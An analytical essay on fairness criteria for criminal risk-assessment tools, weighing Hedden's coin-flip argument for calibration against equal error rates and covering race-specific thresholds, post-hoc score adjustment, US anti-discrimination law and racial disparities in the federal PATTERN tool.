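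It is hard to find anything unfair in the predictor. It ignores the rooms, and the labels it uses have nothing to do with them. No other method could be expected to predict better. The impossibility theorems can't explain the failures either, because they apply only when base rates differ.

The example is a problem for both sides of the COMPAS dispute because its predictor fails ProPublica's test of equal error rates and also the test Northpointe relied on, equal predictive value. Flores and colleagues compared reoffending rates at similar scores, which was the test in that dispute closest to calibration.

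### Clear and borderline cases

Room A's coins are easier to predict than room B's. In room A, predictions are wrong a quarter of the time for the 0.75 coins and an eighth of the time for the 0.125 coins. In room B, predictions about the 0.6 and 0.4 coins are wrong 40 per cent of the time. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because all the coins there are borderline cases, even though it treats any given coin the same way in both rooms.

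Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of a threshold, including people far from it, but the choice of threshold matters only for people close to it. Hedden adopts Corbett-Davies and Goel's idea that fairness concerns those close cases. On this view, the least suspicious Black person a tool flags should be exactly as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags.

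Equalizing the error rates in the two rooms would make the predictions worse. Suppose the predictor changed its prediction from heads to tails for a random quarter of the people with 0.6 coins. The expected false positive rate in room B would fall to 3/10, the same as in room A, but the false negative rate would rise from 4/10 to 5.5/10. People with identical coins would also get different predictions.

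The same can happen with defendants. If most people in one group have either a long record or none, and most people in another have middling records, a tool will make more mistakes about the second group, even if both groups reoffend equally often. Unequal error rates are therefore not enough to show that a tool held one group to a stricter standard.

### What supports calibration

Hedden's coin-flip example does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but it does not establish it as one either. Hedden favours calibration for a separate reason, that a score should be equally good evidence about everyone. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, shows the problem with uncalibrated scores. Suppose that 80 per cent of white defendants with a score of 8 would be rearrested but only 60 per cent of Black defendants with that score, and that a judge who doesn't know this detains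 everyone with an 8. A Black defendant with an 8 then has a 40 per cent chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20 per cent for a white defendant, so the judge has in effect set a lower risk threshold for detaining Black defendants.

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes a related test, base rate tracking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as requiring each group's average score to mirror its base rate. The test is meant to catch scores that exaggerate or hide a real difference between groups. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva considers base rate tracking at least a necessary condition of fairness and thinks "weak calibration" is not enough. Weak calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same frequency of reoffending in every group, but that frequency need not equal the score.

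In an invented example, 90 of the 100 people in one group have a score of 0.9 and 10 have a score of 0.1. In a second group of 100, the numbers are reversed. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people with the higher score reoffend and 40 per cent of those with the lower score do, so the scores are weakly calibrated. But the average scores are 0.82 and 0.18, while the base rates of reoffending are 58 and 42 per cent. Anyone who read the scores as probabilities would think the groups' reoffending rates differed by 64 percentage points instead of 16.

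Full calibration rules this out too, since it makes a group's average score equal its base rate. Base rate tracking is weaker than calibration, and much too weak on its own. If the predictor in room B gave 0.4 to everyone with a 0.6 coin and 0.6 to everyone with a 0.4 coin, the average would still be 0.5 and the predictor would still pass the test. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that weakening calibration to this extent does not escape the impossibility theorems either. However, Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, found a weakened form of calibration, Spanning, that is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

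The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against Eva that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences in risk. Airports, for example, scan everyone's bags, though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. But this objection concerns what officials should do with what they know, since an airport could have accurate risk scores for every passenger and still scan every bag.

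Lippert-Rasmussen challenges calibration more directly in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*. He argues that we don't usually think people who hire staff are unfairly biased because their judgments lack calibration, and that it is difficult to see why algorithms should be held to a different standard. He concludes that calibration is not necessary for an algorithm to be fair either. The demand for consistency is reasonable, and Hedden accepted something close to it in a 2020 blog post, noting that these tests can be applied to any set of predictions, including human ones. But consistency could equally lead to the conclusion that uncalibrated human judgments are unfair too. Few people know whether a manager's "strong candidate" means the same for men and women, because nobody keeps the figures. If the figures showed that 80 per cent of the men so described did well in the job, compared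 with 95 per cent of the women, the women would have a fair complaint that the manager had been demanding more of them.

### Long's argument against equal false positive rates

Long reaches much the same conclusion as Hedden by asking what complaint an individual could make. In Long's example, a teacher marks papers from two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In each section, 80 per cent of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them wrong, and 20 in section 2, four of them wrong. So 10 per cent of the students who deserved an A in section 1 got a B (2 of 20), compared with 40 per cent in section 2 (4 of 10).

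Filbert, who is in section 2, deserves an A but gets a B. He complains that his section made him four times as likely to be marked down. Long replies that the same teacher would have marked his paper the same way in section 1, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been there. If a difference between groups gives nobody a reason to wish to be in the other group, nobody can complain of unfairness because of it, and so the difference does not make the procedure unfair.

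Long then changes the numbers so that the teacher is a little harsher on section 1, giving it 12 Bs, three of which are wrong. Only 75 per cent of the Bs in section 1 are now correct, so Filbert should now prefer to be in section 2, even though section 1's false positive rate is 15 per cent, still well below section 2's 40 per cent.

The argument depends on what stays the same when Filbert imagines himself in section 1. If his paper stays the same, Long is right. If all he knows is that he deserves an A, he should prefer section 1, where students who deserve an A do much better. Patty and Penn (2023) draw a similar distinction, connecting equal error rates with people not envying another group before they are classified, and equal predictive values with not envying it afterwards.

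It makes sense to hold the paper fixed when comparing students, because their section has no effect on what they write. Unless it was bad luck, the higher error rate in section 2 must mean that its A papers looked more like B papers. But a defendant's race may affect his record. A Black man who would never reoffend can grant that COMPAS would have given a white man with his record the same score. He may still believe that if he had been white, the police would have stopped him less often and his record would be shorter. Long's argument shows that the scoring is unbiased, but it takes the record as given.

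Long also argues that equal false positive rates would sometimes lead to absurd policies, such as when a county gives cash to people with a high risk of rearrest. Because Black defendants have the higher base rate of rearrest, equalizing false positive rates would require the county to set a higher threshold for them. It would then deny money to Black defendants while giving it to white defendants with the same risk. This refutes the claim that equal false positive rates are always desirable, but not the narrower claim that they matter when a false positive does harm, as when a court detains someone.

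Long's own proposal is to look at thresholds. A court should detain someone only if the expected value of doing so is higher than that of releasing them, which gives a threshold of

$$p^*=\frac{V_{TN}-V_{FP}}{(V_{TN}-V_{FP})+(V_{TP}-V_{FN})}$$

where each *V* is the value of a true negative, false positive, true positive or false negative. If wrongly detaining someone is twice as bad as wrongly releasing someone, relative to the correct decision in each case, the threshold is two thirds. Base rates do not appear in the formula. If detention does more damage to Black defendants and their families, that could justify a higher threshold for them, but the reason would be the damage and not the gap in error rates. The formula is only as good as the values put into it, and Long concedes that it leaves open how to weigh a right not to be jailed needlessly.

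### Error rates as a warning sign

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that calibration and equal predictive value measure the wrong thing. They concern what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. The right action depends not only on what someone believes but also on how bad the possible mistakes are. A doctor recommended rabies shots for a baby who had been in a house with a bat, even though the baby almost certainly didn't have rabies, because untreated rabies is fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one.

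Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. If jurors could convict Black defendants on the balance of probabilities but needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants, everyone would see that as discrimination. The jurors would be accepting more wrongful convictions of Black defendants than of white defendants to avoid each wrongful acquittal. This ratio seems to offer a way to detect the same double standard in a risk assessment tool. In ProPublica's figures, it is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

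But the ratio can mislead, as Hellman acknowledges. It covers all defendants, including those against whom the evidence is very strong or very weak, so it can differ between groups even when a tool treats equally risky people alike. In Hedden's rooms the ratios are 3 and 1, although the threshold is the same. Hellman concludes that unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness but are not themselves unfair. Hedden's example does not refute this position. The suspicion would end once someone investigated the rooms and found that the coins were assigned at random, whereas someone who investigated Broward County would find reasons to worry about policing.

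Hellman wants such an investigation to cover whether the data are wrong in a way that disadvantages one group, as arrest records may be, and whether the tool compounds an earlier injustice. If people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against a prisoner may be predicting accurately, but it is making him suffer again for a wrong that someone else did to him. The same goes for a tool that uses education to score people who went to bad schools because of their race.

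The objection about compounding injustice is powerful, but it doesn't depend on the error ratio. It would apply to the abused prisoner even if every group had the same error rate. And since different base rates will usually produce different ratios, a court could investigate the base rates directly. But the ratio helps show who is harmed by the difference. "Black defendants are rearrested more often" sounds like a fact about Black defendants, while the ratio draws attention to those among them who were not rearrested and got high scores anyway.

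Fleisher's *Fairness Criteria as Evidence* extends this approach to all the statistical tests. There are counterexamples to treating any of them as necessary or sufficient for fairness, but passing or failing one can still be evidence of whether a tool is fair. Hedden agrees that failing the ten tests may be some evidence of unfairness. The strength of the evidence depends on the people being scored, including the mix of clear and borderline cases.

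In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people in one group relative to another. They draw on P. F. Strawson's idea that people feel resentment when others fail to show them the goodwill they expect. A defendant can resent a court that would more readily tolerate needless detention for people like him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King treat unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives across groups as initial evidence of unequal care.

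This explains why the errors matter to people in a way that calibration does not. But the ratio is poor evidence of anyone's attitudes, for the reason Hellman gives. How officials act once they know about a gap would be better evidence. A county that looked for ways to reduce needless detention when white defendants complained, but ignored the same complaint from Black defendants, would show unequal concern whatever its ratios were.

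### People whom the evidence fails

David Grant's argument is harder for supporters of calibration to answer. Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who are low risk have trouble showing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness".

Suppose that courts release 100 people in a poor neighbourhood, 50 of whom reoffend, and 100 in a rich one, 20 of whom do. A tool that scores people only by where they live gives everyone in the poor neighbourhood 0.5 and everyone in the rich one 0.2, so it is perfectly calibrated for both. If a court had used these scores to detain everyone above 0.4, it would have detained all 50 people from the poor neighbourhood who did not reoffend and none of the 80 from the rich one.

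Hedden could reply that fairness has other requirements besides calibration, such as not using a proxy for race. But a variant of his own example makes this reply difficult. In the variant, the coins have no labels, and all anyone knows is that coins in room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and coins in room B a 0.3 chance. The only way to be calibrated is to score each person by their room. Hedden says this may be a real dilemma, but if one requirement has to go, he is inclined to drop the ban on using group membership. Someone who shares that view has to defend the neighbourhood scores too, at least as predictions. Yet the 50 harmless people in the poor neighbourhood have an obvious complaint, because nobody looked at them individually.

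Hedden's example leaves out this problem because everyone's labelled coin is perfect evidence of their risk. Grant's argument identifies a wrong that calibration can't detect, but it is less clear that equal error rates are the remedy. In the neighbourhood case, a court could equalize error rates by detaining everyone, detaining nobody or drawing lots. Better evidence about the residents would help the court tell which of them are harmless, but none of these methods provides it.

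Seth Lazar and Jake Stone judge fairness by accuracy instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. They argue that if a tool works badly for people because of earlier injustice towards them, whoever adopts it reinforces that injustice.

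This test gives the right answer about Hedden's coins. Predictions are wrong twice as often in room B, but nobody could improve them, so there is nothing to object to even if room B were full of disadvantaged people. Applied to Broward County, the test would be less damning than ProPublica's, because at ProPublica's threshold COMPAS was wrong about 36 per cent of Black defendants and 33 per cent of white defendants. On Lazar and Stone's view, what matters most is whether a better tool was available, and ProPublica's table doesn't show this. Their test also doesn't settle how much accuracy for one group it is reasonable to give up to improve accuracy for another.

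### People are not coins

Unlike room assignment in Hedden's example, race affects where people live, how they are policed and what opportunities they get, and so it affects the features a tool uses. Hedden accepts this. He also accepts that real groups with the same base rate would probably have more similar mixes of clear and borderline cases than his rooms do.

Hedden answers that the example doesn't have to be realistic. One fair predictor with unequal false positive rates is enough to disprove the claim that fairness always requires equal ones. He also offers a version with real people, in which a perfectly calibrated tool predicts reoffending and the people it scores are randomly assigned to two rooms. These people may have suffered many injustices, and the error rates may well differ between the rooms, but the tool still does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

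Hedden's example defeats the claim that fairness requires equal error rates between any groups whatever, but not the narrower claim that it requires them between groups such as races, which have a history that the rooms in the example don't. Someone who makes the narrower claim has to explain how that history makes an otherwise harmless difference in error rates unfair. Grant, Hellman, and Lazar and Stone all try to explain this, which makes their arguments better replies to Hedden than just pointing out that people are not coins.

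*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) starts from a principle of equal protection that avoids many of the counterexamples to equal error rates. But that principle gives the wrong answer in some common cases, for example when a feature used for prediction is itself an effect of the protected characteristic, as a long arrest record can be an effect of race. Hedden's random assignment excludes this kind of case. To handle it, the paper defends a causal principle for distributing the risk of mistakes, but applying that principle requires knowing how much of a person's record is due to race, which is very hard to establish.

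Defenders of equalized odds can also dispute how Hedden counts errors. They might say that predicting heads for a 0.75 coin was not a mistake even if it landed tails, because the coin did favour heads. Counted that way, the predictor makes no errors in either room and satisfies equalized odds. But defendants, unlike the coins, have no labels showing their true chance of reoffending, so a court could calculate only the ordinary error rates, based on what people went on to do.

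How closely the rooms resemble real groups is also a mathematical question. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, considers groups with different base rates where the higher the risk, the more heavily one group is represented relative to the other. Suitably calibrated scores then guarantee gaps in error rates and predictive values. So where real groups fit this pattern, the gaps come with the difference in base rates and don't depend on an odd mix of coins like Hedden's. That makes it more important to know where the difference in base rates came from.

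### Predictions and decisions

Hedden says his conclusion is about predictions. A fair prediction can lead to an unjust decision, and the best remedy may be to change something other than the prediction. He compares this with a rush-hour charge for driving in a city centre, which is harder on poor drivers. A government could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge simple and cut taxes for people on low incomes. Similarly, a county could keep an accurate risk tool and change what happens to people with high scores, or spend money on improving the conditions that lead to crime.

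Some people think a prediction can't be unfair until someone acts on it. Hedden replies that this view would only confirm that his predictor is fair, and that beliefs can wrong people too. He mentions the historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at a Washington club when a guest assumed he was staff because he was Black and asked him to fetch her coat. If prizes and penalties are attached to the coin predictions, some people will be unlucky, but still not because of which room they are in.

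Separating predictions from decisions makes Hedden's conclusion easier to accept, but also narrower. Courts decide how to act on a prediction, and whether a false positive seems unfair can depend on whether it leads to prison or to extra services, as Grant and Sandra Mayson point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hedden uses that fact to argue that no statistic is harmful in every use, and so none is necessary for fairness, but a critic can use it to argue that nobody should certify a tool as fair without knowing how a court will use it.

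Hedden thinks there is sometimes good reason to alter or abandon even a fair tool because of its effects. The companies that sell risk tools can't pass tax reforms, and some remedies are politically impossible. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still want Broward County to stop using COMPAS.

### Choosing a test to suit the case

Some philosophers think the right test depends on the decision. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, begin with whatever justifies giving people different outcomes, such as need, responsibility or the quality of their work. People who are equal in that respect should have the same prospects, whichever socially important group they belong to.

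They rework Long's grading example with more extreme numbers. An algorithm grades papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. It gives As to three Buddhists, two of whom deserve them, and to 300 Muslims, 200 of whom deserve them. Two thirds of the Bs are also correct in each group. The grades are therefore equally reliable for both groups, but only 2 of the 102 Buddhists who deserved As got them, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims who did.

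The Buddhist students' complaint is much harder to dismiss here. If the quality of a paper justifies its grade, students who wrote equally good papers should have had similar chances of an A, and the right test is equalized odds. Equal predictive value would fit a different case. Suppose doctors give patients a drug that helps only those who have a certain disease. Patients from different groups who get the drug have the same chance of benefiting only if the diagnosis is equally reliable in each group.

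For a criminal court, which fairness test is right depends on what justifies detention. If detention is justified by the fact that someone would reoffend, then everyone who would not should have the same chance of release, which favours equalized odds. If it is justified by the risk shown by the evidence, then people with equal risk should be treated alike, which favours calibrated scores and a common threshold. If only past conduct can justify detention, neither test is relevant. Loi and colleagues accept that their principle may often recommend neither. The principle therefore doesn't settle the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, but it turns the dispute into a question about punishment and liberty, which courts are used to arguing about.

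Fabian Beigang proposes changing which people the tests compare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his method matches pairs of people who are alike in every respect except the one at issue, such as race, and applies both equalized odds and equal predictive value to the matched groups. This can remove the conflict between the tests. If the pairs are alike in everything that affects reoffending, both groups will have the same base rate, and a tool that uses only the matched features will give both members of a pair the same score.

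The method cannot be used on Hedden's rooms, since nobody in room A has the same coin as anybody in room B. With defendants, it is hard to decide what to match. Comparing Black and white people with equal numbers of arrests removes differences that unequal policing may have caused, and so may hide the unfairness the comparison was meant to detect. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann make a more fundamental objection. They think that being treated in certain ways is part of what it is to belong to a race or sex in a given society. If so, no one can vary a person's race while holding the rest of their life constant.

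### Doubts about measuring fairness at all

That view of race also raises a problem for the tests, which all sort people by a label in a dataset and compare the results. If heavy policing is part of what it is to be Black in the United States, then a tool that counts arrests takes race into account even without the label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a strong version of this criticism, on which we can learn nothing about fairness between real groups from equal statistics, from a modest one, on which anyone who uses such statistics should defend the idea of race they assume. The strong version goes too far, because the gap in error rates that ProPublica found is worth knowing about however one understands race.

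Hu has also challenged calibration, arguing that no imperfect tool can satisfy it for every group a person belongs to. In 2018, she and Ben Green argued that people who take the impossibility theorems to prove fairness impossible are "mistaking the map for the territory". The theorems prove that certain statistics cannot all be equal, but this does not settle whether a courtroom is fair. Green and Hu are right, and Hedden would agree, but he concludes that people have been using the wrong statistics, while they doubt that any statistic could settle questions of fairness.

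Zhang (2022) adds in *Affirmative Algorithms* that most well-known measures equalize some form of accuracy, and that equal accuracy is not enough for equal justice. A county could jail thousands of people who pose little danger, using a tool that was equally accurate about all of them. Statistics showing that one group bears more of the mistakes can't settle whether courts should detain people on predictions at all. Long, who defends calibration against ProPublica's test, suspects that abolishing most pretrial detention would be fairest.

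## Setting different risk thresholds by race: Broward County and the PATTERN prison tool

The most direct way to equalize error rates in Broward County would be to detain white defendants at a lower level of risk than Black defendants. Two people with the same chance of committing a crime could then get different decisions from the same judge purely because of their race. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) calculated the downsides of such a policy in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*.

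### The cost of equal rates in Broward County

They imagine a county that wants to prevent violent crime but also counts every detention as a cost. Let *Y* be 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released and 0 for anyone else. Let *d* be 1 if the court detains that person and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c* be the cost of one detention, measured in violent crimes prevented. The county wants to make this average as large as possible:

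$$E[Yd - cd] = E[d\,(p-c)]$$

Here *p* is the probability that the defendant will commit a violent crime, given everything the court knows. Detaining someone adds *p* − *c* to the total, so it is a gain only if *p* is greater than *c*. The best policy therefore applies a single threshold, *c*, to everyone.

Now suppose the county must detain the same share of each race. It does best by detaining the riskiest people in each group until it reaches that share. Because the groups have different distributions of risk, the cut-off differs between them.

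Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to separate thresholds. If a court detains some lower-risk members of a group while releasing higher-risk ones, it can do better by swapping them. Releasing a lower-risk person removes more expected false positives than detaining a higher-risk person adds, so the court can detain more people without increasing false positives. The net increase in detainees consists entirely of people who would have committed a violent crime. The best policy therefore sets a threshold within each group, and the thresholds will almost never be the same. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of detaining Black defendants at a risk of 20 per cent or more and white defendants at 10 per cent or more.

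To estimate the trade-offs, they took 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. The model used every available feature except race and ranked people slightly better than COMPAS. They assumed the county would always detain 30 per cent of defendants, roughly the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They set the thresholds on 70 per cent of the data, measured the results on the rest, and averaged over 100 random splits.

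With a single threshold, the county would detain 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among people who were not arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32 and 14 per cent. Removing these gaps had the following costs:

| Requirement | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detain the same share of each race | 17% | 9% |
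| Same false positive rate for each race | 14% | 7% |
| Detain the same share of each race among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that a single threshold would have released the person. If the county had 1,000 defendants and detained 300, equalizing false positive rates would jail about 42 people who would otherwise be free and release 42 riskier people in their place. The 7 per cent is a relative increase, so 100 violent crimes would become 107.

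These figures treat all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful. The sample also seems to share the flaw that Barenstein found in ProPublica's data, which would inflate the rate of violence. This probably matters less for comparisons between policies. The county also need not detain 30 per cent of defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that it could supervise risky defendants in the community or raise the threshold for everyone, which would spare harmless people of every race from detention.

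Corbett-Davies and colleagues also show that a common threshold doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose 20 per cent of Black defendants and 20 per cent of white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone whose risk is above 30 per cent. An official who wants to spare white defendants uses prior arrests to give Black defendants scores of 10, 20 or 40 per cent, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20 per cent. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black defendants. They found no evidence that anyone had done this deliberately, but a careless designer could produce the same result.

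### Adjusting scores after training

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed achieving equalized odds by keeping a tool's existing scores and changing only how those scores lead to decisions.

For each group, the developer calculates the false positive rate and the share of reoffenders flagged at every possible threshold. If both groups can reach the same pair of rates, a separate threshold for each group is enough. Often they have no useful pair in common, because the tool predicts better for one group than for the other. Hardt and colleagues then equalize the rates by randomizing some classifications.

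Suppose that the best threshold for group A flags 20 per cent of non-reoffenders and 60 per cent of reoffenders. The tool works better for group B, where these thresholds are available:

| Threshold for group B | Non-reoffenders flagged | Reoffenders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 45% |
| Middle | 10% | 60% |
| Lax | 50% | 90% |

None of these thresholds gives group B the same rates as group A. But if the court applies the strict threshold to a random two thirds of group B and the lax threshold to the other third, it flags 20 per cent of non-reoffenders and 60 per cent of reoffenders, as in group A. This means it detains everyone in group B above the strict threshold, a random third of those between the two thresholds, and no one below the lax one.

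With these invented numbers, the middle threshold would have caught just as many reoffenders in group B as the lottery, with half as many false positives. The problem with the lottery is that it doubles needless detention in group B without helping anyone in group A. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2023), in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, warn more generally that enforcing a fairness measure can have side effects that don't benefit the people it was meant to protect.

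Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in shifting the burden of poor predictions to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data about the group the tool predicts badly. This argument makes sense for a bank, which loses money when it turns away good customers. It is less convincing for a court, because a mistaken detention mostly harms the person in jail.

The lottery is also hard to justify to a person in group B who loses it, since they could point to someone in the same group with the same score who was released. If only one of the two error rates has to match, a fixed threshold for each group is enough and no lottery is needed, but people of different races with the same score still get different decisions.

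It is also impossible to tell from the statistics alone whether such a correction is justified. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases in which the scores, outcomes and groups are statistically identical. In the first, the most accurate tool adds points for belonging to a group, or for a proxy such as the language spoken at home, and removing those points achieves equalized odds. In the second, the tool uses only wealth, which differs between groups and fully determines a person's chance of repaying a loan. Equalized odds then requires an adjustment for group membership, which they call "corrective discrimination". The same correction thus removes a penalty for group membership in the first case but introduces one in the second.

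### Asking judges to discount scores

A court could also leave the scores unchanged and instruct judges to read them differently depending on the defendant's race. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that we should be open to this in principle, even though it would mean giving up calibration.

His comparison between sentencing and hiring rests on an example in which 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because of past sexism, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee correctly judges 90 per cent of the qualified applicants and 90 per cent of the unqualified ones, whatever their sex. Of the 194 men it considers qualified, 162 (84 per cent) are, compared with only 18 of the 66 women (27 per cent). The committee's verdict means something different for men and women, but few people would say the committee was biased against men.

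The example may show that fairness doesn't require calibration, but it gives little support to the discount. The committee achieves equal error rates without considering sex, whereas the judge has to consider race. Someone could accept the committee and reject the discount because only the discount treats people differently when the evidence about them is the same. A team of Stanford researchers, quoted by Issues in Science and Technology, similarly objected that giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants would violate "the fundamental tenet of equal treatment".

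### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, such as race. Disparate impact means that a rule that doesn't mention the trait burdens one group much more than another without adequate justification. A lower threshold for white defendants is disparate treatment, while a single threshold that detains 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants has a disparate impact.

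The Constitution is much stricter about disparate treatment than about disparate impact. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a racially unequal effect doesn't by itself violate the equal protection guarantee. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), it upheld a Black man's death sentence despite a study showing that killers of white people in Georgia were much more likely to be sentenced to death, because he had not proved purposeful discrimination in his own case. But when a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the classification to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought that race-specific thresholds would probably face this test. The Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, makes such thresholds even less likely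 to pass.

Liability for disparate impact comes from statutes and regulations. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers organisations that receive federal money, including many police forces, courts and jails. The statute forbids only intentional discrimination, but the Justice Department's regulations under it also banned practices with discriminatory effects. After *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), individuals could not sue under that ban, so enforcement depended on federal agencies.

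In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and directed the attorney general to start repealing the Title VI disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department removed them from its own regulations in December 2025, eliminating a federal basis for challenging a county's risk tool because of its effects. An executive order can't repeal state laws or federal statutes, including the disparate-impact liability for employers that Congress wrote into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

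### Arguments about taking race into account

Some uses of race are easier to defend than a separate threshold. Suppose stable housing predicts good behaviour among white defendants but not among Black defendants. A tool that takes race into account can leave housing out of Black defendants' scores, and so make fewer mistakes about those who move often. Hellman argues that the law permits more of this than people usually assume, because race determines only which other facts the tool uses. Using race this way would make the scores better evidence about each person, which a separate threshold doesn't do. But a court could still regard it as a racial classification, since two people who differed only in race might get different scores.

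The legal scholar Aziz Huq, who worked with Corbett-Davies on the Broward calculation, asks in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019) whether a policy harms a racial minority more than it helps, including through the effects of jail on families and neighbourhoods. If detaining Black defendants does more of this damage, that could justify a higher risk threshold for them, as Long also accepted.

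But the damage varies a great deal among people of the same race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a mother who is her children's only caregiver. A judge can consider her children directly, and should do the same for a white mother in the same position.

Sandra Mayson, another legal scholar, only partly supports correction. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), she argues against stripping tools of everything that correlates with race, but also against adjusting them to equalize their predictions. Any method of prediction, including a judge's intuition, carries past inequality into the future. Mayson would prefer that officials respond to high risk with support where they now use force. That would reduce the harm of a false positive for everyone, but it doesn't settle where a judge should set the threshold while jail remains an option.

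Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, discuss the objection that group fairness measures amount to "latent affirmative action" because they give some groups an advantage. They suggest allowing error rates to differ slightly, for example by five percentage points. This would reduce the drawbacks of equalizing error rates, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that separate thresholds are still the best way to meet such a limit on false positive rates. A looser limit brings the thresholds closer together, but they become equal only when a single threshold already satisfies it.

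### What PATTERN decides

The First Step Act of 2018 required a risk assessment system for federal prisoners. The Justice Department developed PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. It adds points for factors such as youth, criminal history and misconduct in prison, and subtracts points for education and completed programmes. Each prisoner gets one score for general reoffending and another for violent reoffending, and each score falls into a minimum, low, medium or high risk category.

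The risk categories affect how soon people leave prison. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes or activities. Those who stay at minimum or low risk over two consecutive assessments earn 15 days. Over 720 days of programmes, the higher rate gives 360 days of credit instead of 240. The First Step Act also generally requires prisoners to be at minimum or low risk, or to get the warden's approval, before they can use the credits to move to a halfway house or home confinement.

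PATTERN has separate versions for men and women. Among people released in the year to September 2019, 46.8 per cent of men and 31.4 per cent of women were rearrested or returned to prison within three years. For violent offences, the figures were 18.9 and 5.5 per cent. A single scale would probably overstate women's risk. The two versions also give features different weights. A current violent offence adds five points to a man's general score but one to a woman's, while a high school diploma takes off two points for a man and six for a woman. So the federal government already scores people differently by group when doing so improves prediction. Courts apply a less demanding test to sex than to race, and in *State v. Loomis* the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted sex as an input at sentencing.

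### Over- and underprediction by race

The Act requires the Justice Department to check PATTERN every year for racial disparities and to reduce any it finds as far as possible. For the 2023 review, researchers calculated the scores that 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019 would have had. They then compared rearrest rates among people of different races with the same score. The table gives the results for men on the general tool. A negative number in the second column means PATTERN overstated the group's risk relative to white men. In the other columns, "higher risk" means a medium or high score.

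| Men | Rearrest compared with white men with the same score | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | – | 19% | 72% |
| Black | −6.6 points | 41% | 66% |
| Hispanic | −4.3 points | 23% | 66% |
| Asian | −9.3 points | 12% | 67% |
| Native American | +12.5 points | 41% | 83% |

The general tool overstated risk by 7.9 points for Black women and 4.4 points for Hispanic women, and understated it by 11.1 points for Native American women.

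In Broward County, Northpointe could reply to ProPublica that a high score was at least as reliable for Black defendants as for white ones. That defence fails for PATTERN's general tool, under which Black men had both a higher false positive rate and a lower positive predictive value than white men. Lowering Black men's scores would therefore improve calibration and narrow the gap in false positives.

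For the tool that predicts violent rearrest, calibration conflicts with equalizing false positive rates. Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be rearrested for violence than white men with the same score, although their false positive rate was already higher, at 47 per cent compared with 29. Calibrating the tool would mean raising Black men's scores, which would widen the gap in false positive rates. Prisoners must be in a lower-risk category on both tools to earn the extra credits.

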